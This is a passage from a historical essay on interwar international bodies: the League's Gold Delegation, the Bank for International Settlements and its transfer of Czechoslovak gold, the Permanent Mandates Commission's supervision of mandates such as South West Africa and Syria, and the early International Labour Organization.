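The League of Nations' *Report of the Gold Delegation of the Financial Committee* (1932) lists eleven members, including the governors of the Dutch and Czechoslovak central banks, a former vice-governor of Poland's, and an officer of the National City Bank of New York. The chairman, Albert Janssen, was a professor, a banker and a former Belgian finance minister. Gustav Cassel, a Swedish economist, and Sir Henry Strakosch, the chairman of a South African mining company, were the most independent thinkers in the group, although Strakosch was close to Norman.

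Some of the experts saw the danger early. At the Delegation's first session in August 1929, two months before the Wall Street crash, Strakosch urged his colleagues to hurry because he expected credit to contract and prices to fall everywhere. Cassel was also alarmed.

The Delegation's first interim report, in September 1930, dealt mainly with the future supply of gold. Hansard (1930) records a British MP citing its warning that there might not be enough new gold by 1934. Earlier that month, the same MP had asked what Britain would do about the report. Philip Snowden, the Chancellor of the Exchequer, replied that the remedies were international and only partly a matter for governments, and that the Delegation had not finished its work. The second interim report, in January 1931, more than a year into the slump, covered the distribution of gold between countries. *The Gold Standard*, a United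 Press Association news report of the time, explains that it still did not directly address whether gold was connected with the depression, because the Delegation had received its terms of reference before the depression began.

Britain left the gold standard in September 1931, and many other countries followed. By the time the final report appeared in June 1932, only about half a dozen countries still applied the gold standard without special restrictions.

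### What the majority and the dissenters said

The majority nevertheless wrote that the gold standard "remains the best available monetary mechanism" and called for a return to it as soon as possible. They blamed its collapse on the war, inflation, tariffs, cartels and an economy that had become too rigid. They sensibly wanted freer trade and a settlement of war debts and reparations. But they also wanted each government to balance its budget and each country to adjust its production costs to the international position, which in a slump could mean lower wages and less public spending. They warned that expanding credit might start a new boom that would be hard to control.

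Four of the eleven rejected this analysis. Janssen, Strakosch and Sir Reginald Mant, a British member of the Council of India, signed the report but added a long note of dissent. Cassel refused to sign, complaining that right and wrong were "mixed up in it in such a bewildering way" that he could not list all his reservations. The dissenters thought that falling prices had caused the depression, and that the main gold-standard countries should expand credit together until prices returned to their 1928 level.

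They also proposed a way to make more gold available. The world's central banks held about $12 billion in gold, but minimum reserve laws kept them from using $8 billion of it. Repealing those laws would increase the usable reserve from $4 billion to $12 billion without any new mining.

The dissenters were less convincing about why gold had piled up in France and the United States. They called reparations and war debts the basic cause. But by the dissenters' own figures, the two countries received $1,364 million in such payments from 1925 to 1928, while their combined gold reserves fell by $163 million. From January 1929 to June 1931 they received $898 million, and their reserves rose by $1,683 million. The payments averaged about $340 million a year in the first period and $360 million in the second, so they cannot explain the sudden change on their own. The dissenters also argued that Americans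 had been lending Germany the money to pay and lent much less after 1928, which fits the figures better.

On the central question, though, the dissenters were closer to the truth. They could already cite Britain, which had kept its wholesale prices higher and steadier than prices measured in gold since leaving the gold standard.

### How the debate stayed narrow

The majority's caution was understandable. Several members came from countries that had recently suffered severe inflation, and they were used to thinking of it as the main danger. Guarding against inflation had been good advice for Austria in 1922, but ten years later prices were collapsing, and the dissenters thought that "the bogey of inflation" was preventing central banks from acting. They added that a League committee should be the last to doubt that inflation could be controlled, since the League had helped several countries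 control it.

The League also had a stake in whether the gold standard was faulty, because its Financial Committee had helped countries join it through the League's loan programmes. The committee had chosen the Delegation's members, and the Delegation wrote the second half of its final report on the assumption that governments would restore the gold standard.

None of the Delegation's eleven members came from a trade union, a farmers' organization or a cooperative. The Economic Consultative Committee, which had included such people, held its last session three months before the Delegation's first. That committee did not specialize in money, and its members might well have shared the usual view of gold. But an outsider could sometimes see what the specialists did not. In 1931 Ernest Bevin, a trade union leader on a British government inquiry into finance, was willing to consider devaluing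 the pound, a step that most of the bankers and economists on the inquiry would not recommend.

Even the dissenters mostly accepted the same doctrine. Janssen, Mant and Strakosch wanted an eventual return to a better-managed gold standard, and thought no other international system would attract as much support. Only Cassel said openly that the difficulties might prove impossible to overcome and that paper currencies might become generally acceptable.

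Some debate survived the doctrine. More than a third of the members, including the chairman, dissented, and the League published their dissents. The pressure for agreement may have done as much damage as the doctrine. Moritz Bonn, a German economist who signed with reservations, complained that a "quasi-unanimous report" by people who disagreed on fundamentals required misleading compromises, and said he would have preferred separate majority and minority reports. Governments reading both would at least have known that they had a choice.

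The League tried again to bring governments together at the London economic conference of 1933, but the conference failed. Britain and the United States had both left the gold standard by then, and President Franklin Roosevelt denounced the "fetishes of so-called international bankers". Central bankers were already meeting elsewhere, with less publicity.

### A bank for central bankers

The Bank for International Settlements (BIS) opened in Basel, Switzerland, in 1930. Governments created it to handle Germany's reparations under a new payment scheme, the Young Plan. Those payments stalled within about a year, and the bank turned to its other purpose, helping central banks cooperate. It called itself a club for central bankers and valued confidentiality, whereas the League at least had to publish its reports. When the Gold Delegation became awkward, Norman supported Harrison's proposal to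 move some of its work to the BIS.

The bank was better insulated than any League committee. Central bank governors and people they chose ran its board, and its rules barred government ministers and ordinary officials from serving on it. The bank paid its costs from its own earnings, so no parliament could cut its budget. Its founding treaty and Swiss charter protected its property and deposits from seizure, even in war.

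This protected the bank from governments but not from its own investments. It had invested in Germany in the early 1930s as part of the Young Plan. In September 1939 these investments amounted to 294 million Swiss gold francs, more than half of its total assets, according to the BIS. Germany continued to pay interest on them, so the bank had a strong reason to stay on good terms with the German government even though it needed no money from any government.

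### The Czechoslovak gold

In the 1930s the Czechoslovak National Bank sent part of its gold abroad for safety, including some to London, where it was held in a BIS account at the Bank of England. German troops occupied Prague on 15 March 1939. A few days later the BIS obeyed an order from the Czechoslovak bank to transfer gold to an account held by the German central bank, the Reichsbank. On 21 March the Bank of England moved gold worth £5.6 million, according to City AM's *The wartime story of the Old Lady and the Nazi gold*, which cites the Bank of England's internal history.

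Both banks' defence was that they had followed a formally valid order. The customer had asked for its own gold to be moved, and a bank that refuses such orders whenever it dislikes a customer's government cannot be neutral. The Bank of England could also argue that its customer was the BIS and that it had no right to ask who owned the gold in the BIS's account. The Bank of England's history, written in 1950, maintains that outsiders "widely misunderstood" what it had done.

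The argument for neutrality is serious. Central banks deposited gold with the BIS because they trusted it not to take sides, and they would have trusted it less if its managers had decided which governments deserved their money. But a signature is valid because it shows what the customer wants, and people in an occupied capital may sign whatever the occupiers put in front of them. The BIS now describes the order as issued "under duress", which it says became known only later. The managers may have had no proof in March 1939, but they knew the German army was in Prague and could at least have delayed while they checked.

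After the Soviet Union took over the Baltic states in 1940, the BIS declined to transfer their gold to the Soviet central bank. Its managers may have learned from the earlier scandal, but the refusal still shows that neutrality did not require them to obey every correctly signed order.

The transfer caused an outcry in the British Parliament when it became public in May 1939. The government could reply that the bank's treaty immunities limited what it could do. Those immunities were meant to protect deposits from seizure by governments, but they also made it harder for a government to keep an aggressor from collecting a deposit.

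During the war the BIS had directors from countries that were fighting each other. It kept receiving interest from Germany, partly in gold, and some of the gold it took from the Reichsbank turned out to be looted. In July 1944 the Allied governments met at Bretton Woods to design the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank. They also passed a resolution, proposed by Norway, recommending that the BIS be liquidated "at the earliest possible moment".

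The conference could only recommend closing the BIS, and nobody carried out the recommendation. European central bankers wanted to keep the bank, and the American officials who had pushed hardest to close it soon lost influence. The BIS returned looted gold after the war, made itself useful by handling payments between western European countries, and still exists. Its insulation helped it survive, but the central banks that owned it probably mattered more, because they needed somewhere to meet and could defend it.

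### Recovery through data

The League's own economists recovered some of their influence through drafting and statistics. When Salter left in 1931, Britain, France and Italy quarrelled over his post, and the League split the work between Alexander Loveday, a British statistician, and Pietro Stoppani, an Italian official, with a Frenchman coordinating them. The staff had no formal right to recommend policies, but they prepared the committees' agendas, drafted almost all their reports, and produced the first sustained set of economic statistics comparable across countries.

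Even governments that had left the League or never joined it used these figures. The staff also hired outside economists to study the causes of depressions. Gottfried Haberler surveyed the competing theories, and Jan Tinbergen tested them against statistics. This was a better method than the Gold Delegation's, because a signed study did not need eleven people to agree on every sentence. Clavin and Wessels similarly contrast the League committees' vague reports with the sharper work its economists published under their own names.

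The staff's views on gold had changed too. In September 1936 the Economic Committee published a report, based on a draft by Stoppani's section, supporting a coordinated "currency adjustment", meaning that France and the other countries still on gold should devalue. Eleven days later Britain, France and the United States announced a currency agreement that repeated much of the report's wording, and France devalued. Before the agreement, Stoppani had hosted secret talks between British and French officials. He had also told governments that if his wider plan for a trade and currency settlement failed, people would blame the League's independent experts rather than the governments.

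The League made the devaluation easier to defend by presenting it as part of an international plan, but did not cause it, since France was running out of alternatives. Britain blocked a proposal in the same report for another world conference. Baughan (2014), reviewing Clavin's history of the League, wonders whether the economic story of these years would have been very different without it. Tariffs and exchange rates probably would not have been. The League's statistics and its studies of rural poverty in eastern Europe are harder to dismiss, because others went on using them.

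### The Bruce Report and Princeton

By 1937 Loveday and Stoppani wanted to separate their work from the League's political failures. Secretary-General Joseph Avenol supported them. The League asked a committee led by Stanley Bruce, a former Australian prime minister, to propose reforms. The committee reported in August 1939.

The Bruce Report recommended that a Central Committee for Economic and Social Questions take over directing the League's technical work from the Council. The committee would have its own budget, and countries outside the League could take part. This would have protected health and economic work from quarrels over security, but it would not have put experts in charge. Representatives of 24 governments would have sat on the committee and could have added up to eight people chosen for their personal knowledge. The League had called government nominees independent for twenty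 years, and it was now proposing to seat governments openly, with a smaller number of independent members.

War broke out within weeks, and an attempt to set up the committee in 1940 failed. The United Nations later adopted parts of the idea in its Economic and Social Council, which also gave organizations such as Freundlich's guild a formal right to be consulted.

In the summer of 1940, after France fell, Loveday took most of the economic staff to Princeton, New Jersey, where the Institute for Advanced Study gave them offices. They wrote plans for the return to peace, some short enough for busy officials to read, and warned governments not to repeat the mistakes made after 1918. The Americans used their work but did not want the public to associate the new institutions with the League. As Baughan recounts, the League's economists were left out of the Bretton Woods conference in 1944, although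 they had spent years studying the problems it addressed.

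## The Permanent Mandates Commission

The Permanent Mandates Commission supervised colonial governments mainly from reports those governments wrote about themselves, much as outsiders now often judge AI companies from the companies' own reports. The League's drug officials could catch a false return by comparing the seller's figures with the buyer's, but the Commission rarely had a second set of figures to compare. Its members publicly criticized South Africa and France after both had bombed people they governed, but both kept their territories.

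### Territories held in trust

After the First World War the victors divided Germany's colonies and the Ottoman Empire's Arab lands among themselves as mandates, rather than annexing them outright. A mandate was a territory that one state, the mandatory power, governed on the League's behalf and under its supervision. The Covenant described the inhabitants as "peoples not yet able to stand by themselves" and called their well-being "a sacred trust of civilisation". The seven mandatory powers were Britain, France, Belgium, Japan, South Africa, Australia and New Zealand.

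The former Ottoman lands, such as Syria, Palestine and Iraq, became A mandates, which were supposed to move towards independence. Most of Germany's African colonies became B mandates, with rules that protected the inhabitants and gave all League members equal trading rights. South West Africa and Germany's Pacific islands became C mandates, which the mandatory power could govern as part of its own territory.

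The idea of governing a territory in trust was older than the League. In 1885 the powers dividing up Africa promised in Berlin to improve the "moral and material well-being" of its people, but they gave nobody the job of checking that they did. The League's supervision was new, and at first the Council interpreted its role broadly. The League of Nations' *The Mandates System* (1945), a study by an official in the Secretariat's mandates section, quotes a report the Council adopted in August 1920. The Council was to examine "the whole administration" of a territory, including whether it served the inhabitants, and to use "extreme prudence" so as not to make the mandatory power's task harder.

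A mandatory power could not easily raise the usual sovereignty objection, because it had accepted the territory on terms that included supervision. Governments argued instead that too much supervision would weaken their authority over the people they ruled.

### Who sat on the commission

The Covenant required the commission, so the Council could not simply abolish it. The Council appointed nine members, and a tenth in 1927 to make room for a German. Most had to come from states without mandates. The Council chose all members for personal merit and, as with the Opium Board, barred anyone whose office made them directly dependent on a government. This rule excluded serving officials, even those of a country without mandates, but allowed university professors.

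The membership rules also allowed retired colonial officials to serve. Most members had long experience of colonial service, as Gordon notes in *Performing South‑west African Expertise in Geneva*. The best known, Sir Frederick Lugard, had been governor of Nigeria. A majority of members had to come from states without mandates, but this did little to reduce the colonial influence, because Italy, the Netherlands, Portugal and Spain had colonies but no mandates. Of the nine members in 1923, only Anna Bugge-Wicksell of Sweden came from a country with no colonies, and none came from a mandated territory.

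A former governor knew which questions to ask about a colonial budget, but he had spent his career on the side of the official answering them. One British member, William Ormsby-Gore, resigned from the commission when his government made him a junior minister for the colonies, and in the summer of 1923 he returned to answer its questions about Britain's African mandates. The League of Nations' *Minutes of the Third Session* (1923) record that the chairman was pleased at the prospect of seeing him again.

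### A year's supervision

Belgium's mandate over Ruanda-Urundi, now Rwanda and Burundi, shows how the yearly cycle worked. The League of Nations' *Report on the Work of the Third Session of the Commission* (1923) gives the dates. The Belgian government wrote a report on its administration in 1922, guided by a questionnaire from the commission, and twenty copies reached the Secretariat on 2 July 1923. The members discussed it among themselves on 24 July, and on 30 July they questioned Pierre Forthomme, Belgium's accredited representative, who had authority to answer for the government.

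After he left, the members drafted their observations, which praised the report's clarity and asked for a map next time. Belgium could add comments before the observations went to the Council. The Council usually agreed with the commission and asked the mandatory power to act on its observations. The League published the observations, the comments and the minutes. By 1939 the commission had held 37 sessions, and its minutes ran to about 8,000 pages.

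The Secretariat also gave members press articles, scientific studies and records of parliamentary debates, but the official in charge said such material could never be the sole basis for action. People in the territories could send written petitions, but only through the government they were complaining about, which could add its own comments. Petitioners elsewhere wrote to the chairman, who set aside trivial complaints and sent the rest to the mandatory power for a reply.

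The commission rejected anonymous petitions, so people who feared their administrators could not complain without giving those administrators their names. It also rejected complaints that were incompatible with the mandate, which made it hard to argue that a country should not be under one.

### No visits, no hearings, no penalties

In 1925 Palestinian Arab leaders petitioned the commission and suggested that it visit Palestine. The Spanish member handling the petition found the official explanations inadequate and supported the idea. The Italian chairman saw great advantages in visits. The Swiss member said his own trip to Palestine had entirely changed his point of view, but he feared that an official proposal would cause an explosion of feeling. The British member called the plan "quite impracticable" because it would put the mandatory power in the position of a defendant.

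The commission postponed a decision and told the Council that it doubted whether it could advise on such a complex matter from documents alone. The Council replied that it wanted only the best judgment the members could form from the information they had.

The Council sometimes chose to send investigators to mandated territories, mostly to deal with disputes between territories or states, such as those over Iraq's frontiers with Turkey and Syria. Governments were evidently much more willing to let outsiders inspect a disputed border than to let them ask the inhabitants how they were being governed.

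The commission could not punish anyone. It advised the Council, where Britain, France and Japan could each normally block a decision. The obvious penalty was to revoke a mandate, but it was unclear whether the League could do so. In 1923 the commission asked the Council to reassure investors who thought mandates could be revoked, describing a transfer to another power as a "very remote contingency". It was trying to attract capital to poor territories, but it was also playing down the most serious threat against a mandatory power.

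The commission's advice had some effect. After it objected that the border between Tanganyika and Ruanda-Urundi harmed local people, Britain and Belgium moved the border in 1923. Tanganyika spent more on public health after the commission asked it to, and France repealed a decree that seemed to favour some countries' trade over others'. The Secretariat's own study gives these examples to show that the system worked, but they mostly concern matters on which governments had little reason to resist the commission.

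### The Bondelswarts killings

The Bondelswarts were a poor herding people in the far south of South West Africa, now Namibia, which South Africa held under a C mandate. In April 1921 the administration raised the tax on a first dog from 5 to 20 shillings, when a local labourer earned 10 to 15 shillings a month. The administrator, Gysbert Hofmeyr, hoped the tax would push people into working for white farmers. But the herders needed their dogs. A priest later testified that when they tried to do without them, jackals killed many of their sheep and goats within about a week.

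In May 1922, after the Bondelswarts stopped police from arresting a former guerrilla leader, Hofmeyr personally led about 400 men against them with machine guns and two aeroplanes. *High Treason* (Gordon, 2022) puts the dead at more than 115 men, women and children, against two on the government side. Counts of the reserve's population ranged from 533 to about 1,300, so the attack may have killed between a tenth and a fifth of the community. When a British MP asked whether London would stop such bombing, Winston Churchill, the colonial secretary, answered that South Africa held the mandate (Hansard, 1922).

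The League's Assembly took up the matter that September and welcomed South Africa's promise of a full and impartial inquiry. Jan Smuts, the South African prime minister and one of the League's founders, assigned the inquiry to three members of his government's Native Affairs Commission. Two of them severely criticized the administration. According to the Australian and N.Z. Cable Association, the inquiry found that the Bondelswarts should have had a warning and a chance to surrender before aeroplanes bombed them. Smuts forwarded the report to Geneva without endorsing it, and his government never supplied the evidence behind it, although the Mandates Commission asked for it repeatedly.

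The commission's main witness was Major Herbst, the territory's secretary, who had helped suppress the revolt. He dismissed his own country's report as biased and avoided saying who had fired first, and the members did not press him. None of the Bondelswarts appeared before the commission, and the members declined to hear the Anti-Slavery Society, a British campaigning group, partly because they doubted its impartiality, though they let the society submit written information.

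Even so, the members concluded that Hofmeyr had exaggerated the danger, that he could have prevented the revolt by acting earlier, and that his forces had used "excessive severity". They also objected to his leading the troops himself, because it left the Bondelswarts with no impartial authority to appeal to. This is good evidence that the commission was independent. But the members relied heavily on two candid South Africans. If Smuts had appointed three men like the dissenter, who blamed the revolt on the character of the Bondelswarts, the commission would have had much less evidence on which to base its criticism.

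Herbst saw a draft of the findings and asked to appear again. He pleaded that criticism would make the administrator lose the respect he needed to govern. The Council's resolution of December 1923 was milder than the commission's report. In it, the Council attributed the trouble to harsh German rule and the unsettling effects of the war, and deplored the "lack of comprehension on both sides".

Hofmeyr kept his post. In 1924 he went to Geneva with maps and photograph albums, and the commission praised South Africa for being the first mandatory power to send its administrator. He boasted of his generosity in releasing Jacobus Christian, the Bondelswarts' leader, whom a court had cleared of conspiracy but imprisoned for bearing arms. In fact Hofmeyr had refused an appeal for Christian's release, and Smuts had then ordered it as part of a general amnesty. Gordon found this in the archives, but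 the commission had only Hofmeyr's account to rely on.

Christian's release also ended most of the League's interest in his people. Herbst had told the commission that the people needed little aid and that the men should look for work. A friend of Smuts who visited the area in 1925 struggled to understand how anyone survived there.

### The bombardment of Damascus

France held Syria under an A mandate. In October 1924 the commission spent two meetings discussing a French report on Syria with Robert de Caix, who had been secretary-general of the French administration there. He promised that France would follow the standard questionnaire the next year (League of Nations, 1924). In the summer of 1925 a Druze leader, Sultan al-Atrash, began a revolt that soon spread across the country. That October, after rebels entered Damascus, French forces bombarded the city.

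When the commission met in Geneva that month, the French report before it covered the calmer period before the revolt, so the members refused to examine it and demanded a special report. This was one of the few kinds of pressure they could apply, and it worked. The League of Nations' *Permanent Mandates Commission* (1925) shows that the Council supported them. France submitted a memorandum to an extraordinary session in Rome in February 1926.

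A Syrian delegation came to Rome and asked to speak. The commission's rules did not allow it, but one or two members met the delegates privately. A written petition demanded that France give up the mandate. The members questioned de Caix sharply, and in March the League published their findings, which the Jewish Telegraphic Agency's *Report of Permanent Mandates Commission on Syrian Situation Published* (1926) summarizes. The members criticized how the earlier French administration had run the mandate, especially its lack of continuity, since Syria had had five high commissioners between 1919 and 1925. The petitioners went further and objected to France running the mandate at all. The agency also reported that the Council put off answering the petition, as Austen Chamberlain, the British foreign secretary, had proposed.

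French forces bombarded Damascus again on 7 May 1926, allegedly killing 600 people. When the new high commissioner, Henri de Jouvenel, appeared before the commission, members accused him of defying the Council's instructions by refusing the rebels' peace overtures. They also complained, according to the Jewish Telegraphic Agency, that his administration had censored their report on Syria. The commission's criticism had evidently not restrained the French army, and the administration had tried to keep it from Syrians.

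Some international lawyers thought France should lose the mandate. But the League upheld French rule, as Susan Pedersen explains in *The return of ‘civilization’*, a chapter of her history of the mandates system.

### The dispute of 1926

The Syrian delegation's visit to Rome prompted the commission to ask the Council whether it could hear petitioners in person. It suggested that hearings might be "indispensable" when it could not otherwise tell whether a complaint was justified. It had also drafted a longer questionnaire for the annual reports. The mandatory powers objected to both at the Council's meeting in September 1926. The Evening Post (1926) reported that Aristide Briand, the French foreign minister, warned of a "danger of abuse" if people in mandated territories could present oral petitions without limit.

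Critics counted every question mark and said the questionnaire had 230 questions. The British Parliament debated it in December, with some good arguments on both sides (Hansard, 1926). Ormsby-Gore, speaking for the government, complained that it asked about officials' pension rights, which had little to do with whether Britain was keeping its trust. He also read out a nearly incomprehensible question on education. But other questions asked how much land still belonged to the inhabitants, and whether people who failed to pay their taxes had to do forced labour. Questions like these could have brought out grievances such as the Bondelswarts' before anyone died.

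The governments' replies were less united than the Council meeting had suggested. Belgium wanted the commission to have wide discretion over what it asked. France had no objection in principle but thought the new questionnaire unnecessary, and Japan found it too detailed. Australia went furthest by denying, according to the Otago Daily Times' *Mandates Commission* (1926), that the Council or any other League body could interfere in "the actual administration".

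Hilton Young, a British MP, thought the questionnaire a minor matter but saw a serious danger in hearings. He argued that a government that had to defend itself in Geneva against its own subjects would lose authority at home, and that a hostile state could pay agents to stir up petitions. He wanted the commission to be a watchman, without the powers of a court of appeal. The risk of foreign meddling was real, but hearings would not have given the commission power to overrule a government. The mandatory powers also did not object to oral evidence from their own representatives.

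Another MP, Sir Robert Hamilton, pointed out that the chief mandatory powers sat on the Council. When it discussed their mandates, each was "both judge and counsel in its own cause", and they could agree to protect one another. The dispute ended in roughly this way. In December the Council asked the commission to reconsider the questionnaire, and in March 1927 it ruled that there was no reason to change the procedure on petitions, though it left open exceptions in particular cases. Commission members could still talk to petitioners privately.

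### What publicity changed

Pedersen argues that the system's main effect came from publicity. In a passage that Maiolo and Robson quote, she writes that the system exposed imperial rule to "an uncontainable wave of scrutiny and 'talk'". Each year, mandatory powers had to explain publicly how they were serving the people they governed, and critics could use those explanations against them. In her view, the League unintentionally helped bring down the European empires.

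The debate in the British Parliament supports the first part of this argument. Leo Amery, the colonial secretary, had spoken of "German territories now incorporated in the British Empire". After criticism, he spoke of incorporating Tanganyika "in the frame of the Empire". William Wedgwood Benn, the MP who had called the debate, thought the new wording little better, but Amery had at least felt a need to change it. South Africa also began sending its administrators to Geneva, which suggests that it cared what the commission wrote.

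Maiolo and Robson reply that public discussion made imperial rule look legitimate while changing nothing. They argue that the League pushed people towards violence by making peaceful protest meaningless, and that this violence then became a reason for continued foreign control. South Africa fits their case, because it learned to present itself better in Geneva but kept its policy of making Africans work for settlers. Their claim about violence fits the Bondelswarts less well, because they had taken their grievances mainly to South African officials.

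The evidence for Pedersen's view is much stronger on the commission's effect on public argument than on its effect on the lives of the people governed. To show that supervision improved those lives, historians would need to compare mandated territories with similar colonies nearby. The increase in Tanganyika's health budget is encouraging, but health spending may have been rising in other British colonies too. Iraq left the mandate system and joined the League in 1932 under conditions the commission had helped to define, but Britain had already promised by treaty to seek Iraq's admission.

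The historian Mark Mazower grants that the commission may have helped in a small way by making international oversight respectable. But he asks how long colonial rule would have lasted without the Second World War and American opposition to empire. The last French troops left Syria only in 1946, which supports his doubt. Molly McCullers, who has studied Namibia, argues that the mandates' vagueness could delay independence indefinitely.

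Namibia also shows how widely the two kinds of effect could differ. South Africa kept the territory after the League closed, and the old mandate gave South Africa's opponents one of their main legal arguments. In 1971 the International Court of Justice advised that South Africa's presence there was illegal, but Namibia did not become independent until 1990.

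## The International Labour Organization

The Treaty of Versailles created the International Labour Organization (ILO) in 1919 to set international standards for working conditions. Unlike the Mandates Commission, which the Syrians who went to Rome in 1926 had no right to address, the ILO gave some of the people affected by its decisions a vote. Trade unionists and employers voted alongside government delegates, and a staff of experts worked for all three groups. This arrangement was the main interwar alternative to insulation, and it led to long arguments over who could speak for workers.

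### Four delegates from each country

Tosstorff (2005), in *The International Trade-Union Movement and the Founding of the International Labour Organization*, calls the trade unions "the real driving force" behind the demand for social policy in the peace treaty. Governments had needed the unions' help with war production, and after the Russian revolution they worried about what workers might do if nothing improved. But officials and academics did most of the work of designing the ILO. The commission that wrote its constitution in early 1919 had fifteen members, only two of them trade unionists. The commission worked from a draft by a few British civil servants, including Malcolm Delevingne, who later did much to build the drug-control system.

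Under the commission's main rule, called tripartism, each state sends four delegates to a yearly conference: two for the government, one for employers and one for workers. Each delegate votes separately, so a country's worker delegate can vote against its government. Samuel Gompers, the American union leader who chaired the commission, wanted one delegate for each group because he feared that governments and employers would combine to outvote workers. A narrow majority preferred the British plan, which gave governments two. Governments would have to implement the conference's decisions, and most members thought these would carry little weight unless governments had a large share of the votes.

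If forty countries send full delegations, there are 160 votes, and a new labour convention needs two-thirds of them, or 107. The 80 government delegates cannot pass a convention alone, but they can with the votes of all the employers or all the workers. The employers and workers together also have 80 votes, so they cannot pass one without some government votes. Gompers was right that governments and employers could outvote workers, though governments and workers could also outvote employers.

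A Governing Body of 24, divided in the same proportions as the conference, set the conference's agenda and chose the director of the International Labour Office, the ILO's permanent staff. Employers and workers held their ILO seats under a treaty, whereas the League's Economic and Financial Organisation consulted business and labour only through a committee that the League could suspend.

### How a convention was made

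In the 1920s the ILO tried to ban night work in bakeries. The Permanent Court of International Justice's *Advisory Opinion No. 13* (1926) records each step.

1. The Governing Body put the subject on the agenda for 1924. Any government could object, and the conference could then keep the subject only by a two-thirds vote. Nobody objected to this one.
2. The office consulted governments and drafted a text.
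3. A committee of the 1924 conference examined the draft. Its employer members wrote a minority report objecting that the ban also covered bakery owners who did their own baking. The conference adopted the text provisionally by 73 votes to 15.
4. In June 1925 the conference rejected a British amendment to exempt those owners, by 73 votes to 36, and adopted the convention by 81 to 26.
5. Each member state then had to put the convention before the authority that could act on it, normally its parliament, however its delegates had voted.

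If the parliament declined to ratify a convention, the state had no further obligation. A state that ratified had to apply the convention and report every year on its application. The conference could also pass recommendations, which gave guidance and needed no ratification.

In 1919 the French, British and Italian delegations wanted a stronger organization, a kind of world parliament whose decisions would automatically become national law. The Americans opposed this, partly because individual American states made most labour law. The compromise left the final decision with each country, but a government could not quietly ignore a convention, because its parliament had to see the text and its unions knew what it contained.

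By 1930 the conference had adopted 30 conventions, and states had ratified them 408 times, an average of about 14 ratifications per convention in an organization with more than fifty members. This was a respectable start, but some of the most demanding conventions fared badly. Britain never ratified the ILO's first convention, on the eight-hour day, and France ratified it in 1927 on condition that Britain and Germany did too. The ILO's founders had expected this difficulty. A country that shortens its working day alone may lose trade to one that does not, and a convention removes that risk only if the country's competitors also join.

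### Albert Thomas builds a following

Albert Thomas, the office's first director, had run French munitions production during the war and was a moderate socialist whom many employers could accept. The Governing Body chose him by eleven votes to nine over Harold Butler, one of the British civil servants who had planned the organization.

Thomas's colleague Marius Viple, in *The strange and wonderful early years of the ILO*, recalls that most governments had expected a modest documentation service. Thomas used the documentation to gain access to ministries. He and his experts toured Europe almost every year and later visited the Americas and the Far East. The experts drafted social insurance laws for governments that had none, and Viple says the visits usually led to a ministry of labour where a country lacked one. He may overstate the visits' effect, but each new ministry gave the office government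 contacts, much as study tours did for the Health Organisation. Thomas also courted reformist unions, sympathetic employers and the cooperative movement, all of whom could press governments from inside their countries.

He had few formal defences against the Governing Body. For the 1923 budget, it left planned posts unfilled and rejected his requests for more money. The following year, his budget of about six million francs fell by a million, and many officials lost their jobs as a result. The Governing Body also cut a floor from his new headquarters during construction. When an expert office answers to its constituents, they can cut its funding, and governments held half the seats on the Governing Body.

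Much of this story comes from people who admired Thomas. Van Daele (2008), in *The International Labour Organization (ILO) in Past and Present Research*, notes that the ILO published a good deal about its own history, often for anniversaries. Viple claims that his trip to Geneva helped Thomas choose the first headquarters, but notes added to Viple's memoir show that Thomas had probably signed the lease before Viple went.

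Thomas's ambitions were real, though. Edward Phelan, who headed the office from 1941 to 1948, explains in *Recalling Albert Thomas* that Thomas saw social justice as a positive policy for securing people's political, economic and moral rights, which went well beyond removing injustices. Few subjects seem to fall outside that definition, but France tried to exclude one in 1921.

### France takes farm work to court

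The Governing Body put farm labour on the agenda for the 1921 conference. France first argued that the time was wrong. Three weeks before the conference, it added that the treaty did not mention agricultural workers, so the ILO might have no power over them.

The delegates voted 74 to 20 that they had the power. Because of France's objection, each item then needed two-thirds of the vote to stay on the agenda. The item on farm working hours got 63 votes to 39, five short of the 68 it needed, and came off the agenda. The other items stayed on easily, and the conference adopted three conventions and seven recommendations on farm workers.

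France took its objection to the League Council, which asked the Permanent Court of International Justice whether the ILO could deal with "the conditions of labour of persons employed in agriculture". The court's *Advisory Opinion No. 2* (1922), dated 12 August, held that it could. Opponents of the ILO's power had argued that states gave up some sovereignty by joining, so its powers should not be stretched by interpretation. The judges granted that there might be "some force in this argument", but said that the question was still what the treaty meant. The treaty referred to improving conditions of labour in general, and the judges did not believe it silently left out an industry that employed more than half of the world's wage-earners.

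The opponents also relied on the French text, because *industriel* usually refers to manufacturing. The judges consulted French and English dictionaries, found that the word could cover farming, and decided that the context mattered more. They added that the opponents' reasoning would also exclude sailors and fishermen, whom the ILO had dealt with in 1920 without any such complaint.

France had also asked whether the ILO could consider ways of organizing and developing farm production. Thomas told the court that the ILO could not and had never thought of trying. France still wanted a ruling, and the court gave one the same day. The Permanent Court of International Justice's *Advisory Opinion No. 3* (1922) held that production methods as such lay outside the ILO's field, although the ILO could consider how its labour rules would affect output.

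Thomas argued the ILO's case himself against the government of his own country, where he had been a minister. Viple suggests that Thomas did so without the Governing Body's permission.

### The baker's own oven

The employers' group used the court too. After losing the vote on night baking, it asked for a ruling on whether the ILO could regulate work done by employers themselves. Without that power, the ban would have been hard to enforce, since a master baker working alone at night could sell fresh bread at breakfast while a competitor with employees could not.

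Most of the Governing Body thought the answer was obviously yes, but it agreed without opposition to send the question to the court. It narrowed the question to whether the ILO could regulate employers' work "incidentally", in order to protect employees.

In July 1926 the court ruled that the ILO could propose rules that also restricted employers' own work. The judges thought it inconceivable that governments had meant to stop the ILO from proposing measures essential to protecting workers. Laws that closed shops at certain hours already restricted owners as well as staff, and the 1906 treaty against white phosphorus in matches bound everyone who made them. The judges declined to discuss sovereignty and individual liberty as political theories, but they pointed out that governments had kept their "full, free, individual legislative power", since the ILO could only propose. Thomas had again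 argued the case in person. He was well suited to it as a baker's son who, according to Mayer's *The ILO during World War II*, had studied by the light of the oven.

### Why a court helped

The conference's vote of 74 to 20 could hardly settle the dispute over farm labour for France, because the delegates were judging their own powers. The Council could hardly settle it either, since France could block its decisions. A defeat in court was probably easier for France to accept than a defeat by Thomas or the British government. The court also heard groups that the Council would not have heard, including the employers' organization and two union federations, which spoke alongside Thomas in 1926.

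No court ruled that year on whether the Mandates Commission could hear petitioners, so the mandatory powers on the Council helped decide a question in which they had a stake.

The court succeeded partly because of the questions it received. In 1922 the Council dropped part of France's first question, which had asked how far the ILO's powers over farm labour extended, and in 1926 the Governing Body sent the judges only the easier half of the employers' complaint. The stakes were also low, because a broad reading of the treaty only let the ILO propose more measures, and French farmers would not have to obey a convention that France had not ratified. If the conference had been the world parliament that France once wanted, the judges would have faced a much harder case, and a government that lost might have left the organization.

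### Experts first, then delegates

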